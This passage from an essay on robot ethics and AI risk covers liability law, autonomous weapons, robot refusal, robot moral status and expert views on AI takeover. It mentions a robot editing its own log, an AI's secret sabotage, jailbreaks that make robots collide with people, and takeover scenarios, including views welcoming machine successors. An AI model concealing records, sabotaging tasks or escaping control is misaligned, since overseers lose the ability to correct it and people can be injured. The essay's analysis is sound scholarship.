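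A smaller gap remains when the maker has tested the robot thoroughly and set sensible limits, and the home has followed every instruction, but the robot still hurts Mrs Hall in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Accidents that are nobody's fault already happen, and Matthias notes that societies spread their cost through taxes and insurance. But robots could make them more common in places where a careless nurse would once have had to explain herself, and Mrs Hall might receive compensation but no meaningful apology.

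### Liability without blame

Mrs Hall's lawyers may not have to show that anyone was to blame. Under strict product liability, a maker pays for the injuries a defective product causes, even if the maker took reasonable care. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it would be in court.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The older rules still apply to earlier products. Under the new directive, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, so the maker could not escape liability just by showing that the robot learned its habit in the nursing home. If the technology is so complex that Mrs Hall would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court can presume one once she shows that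 it is likely.

The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault where a product is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might help the maker in the cases Matthias has in mind. The EU directive keeps a similar defence, though member states can restrict it. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, and Mrs Hall could point to the valve. In all three places, she might also sue the nursing home for negligence.

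Legislators can decide in advance who is legally responsible for a machine's actions. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK did this for driverless cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes the driver's place in law while the car drives itself. German law makes the "keeper" of a highly automated car, someone like its owner, strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that the German rule overlooks the manufacturer, the operator and the firm that updates the software. They also worry that uncertainty about how courts will apply product liability could discourage firms from building useful robots.

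All of these rules work better if investigators can find out what the robot did. Perlo and colleagues point out that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires firms to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. A more basic problem is that the household robot edited its own log, and a log is much better evidence if the robot cannot change it.

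### Weapons and human control

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. The AI has not misidentified them, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow considers who should be tried when an AI does it.

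If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. Even without a warning, the programmers may have been unable to predict or control the aircraft's choice, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The case for holding the commanding officer responsible seems stronger, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But unlike a shell, the aircraft chooses its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the decision is the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.

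The only remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Engineers could lock it in a hangar or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the aircraft suffered in a way that people would regret if it later proved innocent. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions outside their commanders' control but cannot fully understand what they are doing. Since the ethics of war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

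The argument assumes a strong kind of autonomy, whose nature Sparrow concedes is somewhat mysterious. A weapon controlled by a neural network could be unpredictable without having that kind of autonomy. If its behaviour is predictable enough for a commander to use it responsibly, he can be held responsible for the result, as he is with artillery. If he cannot tell whether it will spare people who surrender, he can be held responsible for deciding to deploy it. On this view, the worst cases involve reckless commanders, and the responsibility gap shrinks to unforeseeable accidents, as it did in the nursing home example.

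In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept a "blank check" of responsibility for whatever the robots do. That would give the families of the dead someone to hold to account, and a general who volunteers has less reason to complain of unfairness than an officer a court picks out afterwards. It is less clear that accepting blame makes a person blameworthy, though a general who signs for a weapon he doesn't understand may already deserve blame for signing.

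Sparrow later argued that using autonomous weapons is also wrong because it shows no respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, denies that they differ from accepted weapons in this way. Killing a soldier with a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away arguably shows no more respect.

Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013, when the British group Article 36 popularized the phrase. The word "meaningful" is there because a person can approve every strike and still control very little. Suppose an operator has three seconds to accept or reject a target that a computer has marked as hostile, and no way to check the computer's work. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, for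 example by holding fire when someone surrenders. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The second condition comes close to forbidding the use of any weapon that opens a responsibility gap.

States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, and the Secretary-General has called for a treaty by 2026. Sparrow doubted that armies would keep requiring human approval, because speed, jamming and competition push them to drop it. Similar pressures push firms to supervise robotaxis less, but no one has the power to stop every army the way a regulator can order a taxi firm off the road.

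### Harms that need no misaligned goal

The scald and the air strike are physical harms, but Perlo and colleagues also list informational, economic and social ones. Many of the harms they list can occur without any conflict between the robot and its makers.

Physical harm can be accidental or deliberate. A robot might put a full glass of milk on a sloping table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off. Several reports that Perlo and colleagues cite found that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Researchers have also shown that attackers can use prompts to bypass the safety rules of a robot's language model, much as they do with chatbots, and make the robot perform dangerous actions such as deliberately colliding with people. Unlike a chatbot, which can give someone instructions for causing harm, a robot without its safeguards can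 injure people directly.

The informational risks are surveillance and false information. A household robot can see and hear what happens throughout the home, and may detect changes in how a grandparent walks from one year to the next. Data protection law normally requires someone to identify who collects personal data and on what grounds, but a visitor may not know that the robot is recording or how to opt out. The robot may also mislead the family, either because its model produces false statements or because its maker wants it to promote a particular view.

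Robots that work perfectly can still cause economic harm if they replace workers, enrich their owners and so contribute to gradual disempowerment. Robots can cause social harm by discriminating, as when a security robot treats people differently because of their skin colour, or by becoming a lonely person's only companion. Perlo and colleagues mention people who fall in love with an AI system and are distraught when the company behind it changes it or resets its memory.

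A comparison of these risks with existing rules for conventional robots, driverless cars and software agents found the most coverage for physical and informational harm. It found significant gaps in all three sets of rules for job losses, inequality, the concentration of power and emotional attachment. Even the rules on physical harm fit household robots badly. Driverless cars are relatively straightforward to regulate because they mostly stay on roads. The Machinery Regulation bars a machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space", but nobody has yet explained what that space is for a robot that cooks, cleans and helps someone up the stairs.

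### When a robot should say no

Some of these harms come from people's orders, and a robot could prevent them by refusing. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University set out five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it:

1. The robot knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
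4. Its social role obliges it to obey this person.
5. The task breaks no moral or other norm.

Briggs and Scheutz programmed a small humanoid robot to check orders before obeying them. Standing near the edge of a table, it refused an order to walk forward because its sensors found nothing ahead to support it. When the person repeated the order, it objected that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it accepted the next order and walked. They also distinguished supervisors, who could give ordinary orders, from administrators, who could give a reserved set as well.

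The robot did very little moral reasoning, because its programmers had written the rules that an action is unsafe if it might harm someone and that walking off an edge might do so. It also accepted the promise without question, which would be dangerous in a home because a burglar could make promises too. The demonstration still shows that designers can make refusal an ordinary part of a robot's behaviour.

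A robot can also be right to act against its maker's interests. Suppose that after the scald, the maker orders the robot to delete the temperature record before inspectors arrive. Deleting it would save the maker money and perhaps its reputation, so a robot that refused would be acting against the maker's interests. Most people would think it should refuse. Premise 3 therefore describes a danger only if the makers' ends are acceptable or the robot's are worse.

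Human institutions rely on this kind of refusal. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, the interviewer compares the robot to soldiers, who must follow orders but are supposed to use their judgement when an order seems illegal. However, a robot that judges wrongly cannot be tried in court as a soldier can, so its duty to refuse has to come with some other check on its judgement.

### Who may overrule it

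*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot must give its reasons when it refuses an instruction, and that people should sometimes be able to overrule it. They cannot overrule a refusal if the task is impossible. A patient who asks for a glass of water should not be able to call a nurse robot away from another patient whose heart is stopping. But a passenger could make a robot taxi take an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital, provided he understood that it was illegal and accepted liability.

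One proposed general rule is that a user cannot overrule a refusal that protects other people's safety, because those people have not agreed to the risk. If only the user is in danger, the user may insist. The proposal is inconsistent on this point, since it would also prevent anyone from sending a robot guide dog and its blind owner across the road in front of a speeding car. Under the same proposal, a refusal that protects the robot can be overruled in an emergency.

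The harder cases are orders that are illegal or immoral but not physically dangerous. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule a machine that refuses such orders too, if the users accept liability, because they regard machines as tools that extend people's will. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send fraudulent emails. A fraudster would accept liability if he expected never to be caught, and his victims, like bystanders near a dangerous machine, have not agreed to the risk. The rule about third parties should protect these victims too.

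The maker should not have final authority over everything either, since the maker gave the order to delete the temperature record. Legislators could bar private parties from giving a few kinds of orders, such as orders to destroy evidence or imprison someone, and let regulators test whether robots refuse them. How a robot refuses matters as much, because open refusal, unlike secret sabotage such as Gemini's, leaves people in charge of what happens next. Designers can therefore let a robot decline to act without letting it deceive people or resist correction. The drawback is that a dishonest maker could retrain the robot until it obeyed. If the record were outside the robot's control, inspectors would at least have a chance of catching the maker.

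How a robot words its refusal also affects whether people keep working with it. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot refusals, cites earlier studies in which people reacted less negatively when a refusal combined empathy with a concrete explanation or an alternative. Such wording could also make a bad refusal more persuasive.

### What people might owe to robots

Sparrow's test for punishment implies that if a robot could suffer enough for punishment to make sense, people could also wrong it. An army that built such robots to spare its soldiers should be as troubled by the robots' deaths as by the deaths of human soldiers.

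In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be servants that people own, and that nobody should mistake them for people. The title offended many readers, but Bryson holds that a properly designed robot would not be a slave, because there would be nobody there to enslave. People choose a robot's goals and abilities, so she thinks engineers should never give it anything that would give people a duty towards it. One reason is that time and affection given to a robot may come at the expense of a person. Another is that a firm can avoid blame when something goes wrong by presenting its robot as a responsible being. Bryson also wants robots to be replaceable, with backed-up memories, so that nobody has to risk their life to save one from a fire.

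*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues that some possible AI systems would deserve the same moral consideration as people. If one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why, and there could be AI systems that differ from people in no relevant way. Neither being made of silicon nor having a designer seems relevant in itself. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creators would owe such beings more than they owe human strangers, much as parents have special duties to children they chose to have.

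The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Bryson mainly says what people should build, while Schwitzgebel and Garza say what people would owe if they built something else. The important dispute is whether makers can reliably follow Bryson's advice. An engineer can leave out pain nerves like those Dr. Gall fits in *R.U.R.*, but nobody knows which physical processes produce experience. The makers of a foundation model also do not choose each of its internal workings. They might unintentionally create a being that can suffer, just as they might create one with the wrong goal.

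### The contented servant

A maker could try to avoid the problem by building a robot that loves its work. Steve Petersen defends this in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). If a robot really wants to do the laundry, he argues, letting it do so need not wrong it, even if it is a person in the moral sense. Unlike a human slave, the robot would not be kept from another life that it wanted.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a space probe with a mind like a person's that flies into the Sun to collect a few days of data. Its designers have made it want to do so, and it dies delighted. No one has forced or deceived it, yet something seems wrong with creating a person who values its life so little. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI with human-like moral status should have self-respect and the freedom to reconsider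 the values its makers gave it.

That proposal clashes with the safety measures for shutdown. Engineers want a robot that does not care whether it is switched off and does not try to protect its goals. If the robot has no experience, this is good design. If it has the moral status of a person, its makers have deliberately produced someone who will not object to being killed. This is a strong practical argument for Bryson's advice, because controlling a robot is much less morally difficult if it cannot be wronged.

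Nobody can yet check whether a particular robot is conscious. Its words are poor evidence, since a model that has learned from human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues instead listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and scientists deny.

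Mistakes in both directions could be expensive. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain model of robot suffers when its owners overwork it, and the maker sells ten million:

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000

If ten million identical robots each have a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of suffering robots is 100,000. But because the robots are identical, probably either nearly all of them suffer or nearly none do. Treating them all as people would also do harm if they felt nothing. A family might go without a holiday to keep paying for a robot that begged them not to cancel its subscription, or a government might hesitate to shut down a dangerous fleet. If the robots could vote, their maker might control ten million votes.

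Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against building machines whose moral status is seriously in doubt, and recommend designing the rest so that people's feelings about them match their real status. For example, a vacuum cleaner should not scream when someone unplugs it. This advice is easy to follow for simple machines, but a firm that sells companion robots earns money by making them seem to care. There may also be a reason to treat machines decently even if they feel nothing. Kevin Kelly writes on his blog The Technium that the relation of master and slave is "toxic to us", whatever it does to the AI. Kant made a similar argument about cruelty to animals. The argument is plausible for robots that look and talk like people, but it needs evidence that habits people form with robots carry over to how they treat other people.

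### The kindly master

A last wrong is the loss of human freedom. It requires a machine that people could not stop (premise 4), but it does not require a conflict of goals. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligent AI that cares about people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. He argues that people would lose their freedom even if these researchers succeeded.

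Sparrow relies on the republican idea of freedom from political philosophy, which Philip Pettit has developed in recent decades. On this view, people are free only if nobody could stop them at will from doing what they want, whereas a more common view requires only that nobody does stop them. Pettit defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no effective way to contest its use. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose, so that it goes where it likes until the rider changes his mind.

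Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It would help if the machine asked people what they wanted before acting, but citizens are free under a government because they can also remove it, and nobody could remove a superintelligence that did not want to go. For Sparrow, even a guarantee that it would never want to harm people would not be enough, because their safety would still depend on what it wanted. Its designers would have to make it incapable of acting against people's interests, and he doubts that they could. If they fixed its idea of those interests and got it slightly wrong, people would also be stuck with the mistake.

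The philosopher Morgan Luck objects in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that the same argument would apply to God. A perfectly good, all-powerful God could also interfere in people's choices, and people could not overthrow God. If Sparrow is right, everyone who values freedom should hope that God does not exist, which even many atheists would find strange.

Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is good overall, not as much as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. If the friendly AI cannot act against human interests, the aliens die or fall under human rule. If it can, it stops the attack. The second AI dominates people, yet the second future is plainly better. Luck also points out that parents have power their children cannot contest, and that removing this power would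 harm the children more than leaving it in place.

Luck is right that domination can be better than the alternative. But his example does not settle whether anyone should build the dominating machine, because he stipulates that it intervenes only for the right reasons, and the people deciding could not be sure of that. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. The comparison with parents also leaves out two important limits on their power: a court can take a child away from parents who abuse it, and their power ends when the child grows up.

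## The range of positions on the risk

People who have thought about this argument disagree about how likely machines are to displace humanity, and a few disagree about whether that would be bad. Someone who puts the chance near zero and someone who thinks it almost certain may both regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. Others expect machines to take over and welcome the prospect.

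### Stopping development

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the book as the most extreme form of a warning that experts have given for years.

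Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 3 by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, so people came to like sweetness. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy, and many now choose drinks made with them, such as diet cola. Nobody who knew only what evolution had selected for would have predicted this. Training likewise strengthens whatever tendencies score well, so a very capable machine could develop goals that its makers would never have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that hardly any such goals would be best served by keeping people alive.

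Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 4 by arguing that people get only one try. Engineers can learn from the failures of a machine too weak to overpower humanity, but if the first machine that is strong enough has a bad goal, nobody will be left to apply the lesson. They therefore want an international treaty that bans further development, forbids anyone to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring, and allows governments to use force to uphold it.

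The comparison with evolution leaves out the developers, who can inspect a model, find a fault and retrain it. The researchers who scattered the coins in CoinRun corrected a wrong goal this way, though they already knew where to look. The "one try" argument also depends on a fairly sharp line between machines too weak to win and machines that can. If their power grows gradually, partial failures such as the attack on Hugging Face will come first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cleverer machines will fail in new ways, which is a good reason to worry but falls well short of showing that everyone will die.

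Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the reasoning he gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the software modified itself and people tried to misuse it. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, he argues, and an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

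Some invented numbers show why the time span matters. If a superintelligence has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the yearly risk of disaster stayed at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 years would be below 1%. If engineers halved the risk every decade, the chance of surviving the century would be about 82%, and it would hardly fall after that. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but the probability of disaster depends on how quickly people can reduce the risk.

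Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had earlier brought similar fears to a wide public. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he predicted that machines would rule by the middle of the 21st century and use people as labourers. He reasoned that people dominate other animals through intelligence, so more intelligent machines would dominate people. Like Turing's argument, his doesn't explain why machines would want to rule. Warwick proposed that people upgrade themselves, and in 1998 he had a chip implanted in his arm.

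Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer firm Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine in 2000. His main concern was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that copies itself can turn one mistake into millions. Joy proposed that people give up research in the most dangerous areas, and he took hope from the United States' decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons. That precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union later signed a treaty against such weapons and secretly kept making them. Anyone who wants to stop AI today would also have to detect cheats, although large data centres are easier to find than germs.

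### Reducing the risk

A larger group thinks the risk is serious but that people can reduce it. They accept that machines may well match human abilities and work unsupervised, but think premises 3 and 4 depend on what engineers and governments do next. Stuart Russell, for example, wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want. He also wants governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine, though according to Prothom Alo he suspects this may take "a massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster". He thinks human misuse is the greater danger for the next year or two.

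Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes building AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such a system could act as a guard on a robot. Before a household robot moved a grandfather's walking frame, for example, the guard would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. The guard would have to be nearly as capable as the robot to detect the harm in a clever plan, and its makers would have to be right that it had no goals. Even if both conditions were met, it would protect people only from robots whose makers installed it.

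Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He doubts that people can keep a more intelligent machine submissive. He knows of only one case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it, that of a mother and her baby, so he suggests giving machines something like maternal instincts. That would remove the conflict in premise 3, but if premise 4 still held, people would have the kindly master that Sparrow objects to.

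Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the industry needs to slow down. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on such risks, stresses a more gradual loss of control. He told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing AI more and more power as they automate the economy, and that they already delegate decisions to it about whom to kill in war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

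This group divides over whether a company can make AI safer by building it. Anthropic argues that a careful firm at the front can develop safety methods and influence the rest, whereas if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would take its place. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after also working at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He argued that the firms all keep racing because each believes nobody else will act responsibly. Anthropic and Coxon can both be right about the incentives. A firm that stops alone may achieve little, which is a reason for a binding agreement but doesn't show that racing is safe.

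### Doubting the danger

Other researchers think the danger is remote, or that the argument for it misunderstands how technology develops. Yann LeCun argues that machines will have no drive to dominate. According to Koçak and colleagues, he also said in a podcast interview that superintelligence would emerge gradually, with countermeasures at each step. If an AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant, at least as clever as the attacker, would block the attempt like a spam filter. He also said that no single machine or company would keep a decisive lead, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

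LeCun wants people to keep building, spread the technology widely and fix problems as they appear. His argument is a good answer to the worry that a single machine will leap ahead of the rest. It is weaker if many machines share a fault, because the defending assistant may then have the same fault as the attacker. The comparison with a spam filter is also limited, because a spam filter's mistakes do little harm. A filter that misses one message in a thousand is excellent, but the same failure rate would be far too high for attacks that could each kill millions.

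Rodney Brooks, whose doubts about robot dexterity bear on premise 1, also objects to how people imagine the future. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he criticises stories in which a superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise like the present one. He argues that people will have lived with many less capable machines by then, and will have changed their laws, habits and defences. This makes a sudden surprise less likely, but it gives less protection against dependence, because people might also get used to letting robots run the power stations.

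The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most systematic version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of a method from its widespread adoption, which usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A model that plans brilliantly may still be unable to do much if nobody gives it passwords, money or machinery, and firms have a commercial reason to withhold these from a system they cannot rely on.

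This amounts to denying premise 2, at least for consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of people's future work will be controlling AI. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as better computer security and screening for dangerous germs, which helps whether an attack comes from a person or a machine. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted firms because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

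The slow arrival of useful humanoids fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual change. Software fits it less well, because companies gave agents passwords and network access within a few years of inventing them. Waymo has one remote assistant for about every 43 vehicles, which also suggests that human control can become limited once a machine is usually reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the speed of change, people have more time to prepare but may still need to.

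### Putting present harms first

Some critics think the risk of extinction gets too much attention. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that AI's harms come from what people and companies do, and that talk of powerful machine minds draws attention away from exploited workers, biased systems and firms that avoid accountability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar criticism that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

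One can hold this view without rejecting any of the five premises, because it is mainly about priorities. Legislators have limited time, and harms happening now have identifiable victims. The critics add that frightening predictions can be good for business. Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to sell shares to the public soon, and sceptics say warnings of doom make their products look powerful enough to deserve large investments. The critics want governments to make companies disclose how they train their systems, pay for the harm they cause and respect workers' rights.

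*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made participants more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. An online experiment cannot show how legislators divide their time or funders their money, so the critics could still be right that extinction talk distracts those groups. Many measures address both kinds of risk. For example, a log that a robot cannot edit helps an injured patient sue, and it would also help investigators notice that a fleet was hiding something.

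### Welcoming robot successors

Hans Moravec expects most of what the pessimists expect, but he welcomes it. In *Mind Children* he describes future robots as humanity's offspring, created by human minds. Parents hope their children will surpass and succeed them, and he sees robots taking over from humans in the same way. On this view, biology is one stage in the history of intelligence. People could retire comfortably while their artificial descendants explored the universe, which human bodies are badly suited to do.

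Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that people should prepare for machines to succeed them instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking this inevitable: humanity has no unified government that could decide otherwise, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton suggests that people treat such machines as children, trying to pass on good values without insisting on controlling them for ever, and he finds it odd to want greater beings to remain servants.

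Sutton's first three steps could be true without the fourth, which repeats Warwick's assumption that intelligence brings dominance. Even if all four are true, an inevitable event is not necessarily a good one; most people think medicine is worthwhile even though everyone dies.

The stronger objection is that almost none of the people who would be replaced have agreed to it. People may choose their successors, but greater intelligence gives no one the right to take their place. The researchers who build the machines would be deciding for some eight billion others, most of whom have plans for themselves and their children. If the machines took over by force, nothing they achieved afterwards would compensate the people they killed.

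A defender can reply that no generation consents to the next one. Victorians would have hated much about the present, yet few people think they had a right to prevent it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants human values never to change. But Victorians lived out their lives, and the people who replaced them could ask their advice, love them and vote. A succession would answer most of the objection about consent if everybody lived as long as they wished and could still refuse it, but Premise 4 describes machines that people cannot refuse.

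It also matters whether the successors could enjoy their future. If robots had no experiences, they could fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes, and none of it would be good for anyone. Moravec's comparison with children assumes that the robots would have lives worth living, which nobody can yet check.

### Numbers people have given

Elon Musk, whose companies make both AI models and humanoid robots, is often quoted as putting the risk at 10 to 20%. On a podcast with Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025, he was asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". He answered "maybe 10%" and gave a time frame of ten years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He then said the glass was "80 to 90% full", which is presumably where the 20% comes from.

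Musk did not repeat the 10 to 20% figure in July 2026. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the interviewer twice reminded him of it. He replied that the risk was "not zero", that he had decided to look on the bright side, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. The summary on one transcript page, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says he maintained the figure, but only the interviewer mentions it in the transcript. The Economist's article *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

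In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

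Other estimates are higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he put it at 10 to 20% within thirty years.

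### What surveys find

Individuals who announce a number may be unusual, so surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general think. AI Impacts has run the largest series since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% in the 2023 round.

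The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which is a slight exaggeration.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and 2,052 replied. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Because the response rate was only 10%, the result could be too high if worried researchers were keener to answer, or too low if they were tired of being asked. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

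Answers also depend heavily on wording. The median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automated until 2098. Doing every task seems to include doing every occupation, and the survey's designers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can change a date this much, it could presumably also change a probability from 10% to 5%.

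The Forecasting Research Institute defines its disaster more narrowly. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it surveyed its panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress by 2030. Slow progress means AI that is only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans in mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

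| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is close to premise 1. The median expert therefore thinks that even if machines match people in mind and body by 2030, there is only a 10% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity this century. But that is about five times the risk in the slow scenario, and experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk in the rapid scenario to AI.

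The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. The paper counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that caused losses on that scale would qualify even if nobody died.

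*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, gives no single estimate of how likely a future loss of control is and finds that experts disagree widely about it. Researchers agree somewhat more about what to do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which over half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

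### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Several estimates use the figure of 10%, but for different events. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years at 10% or more. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no end date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Of the three, only the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers a disaster that kills a billion people but lets the rest recover, and only AI Impacts' covers robots taking permanent control without hurting anyone.

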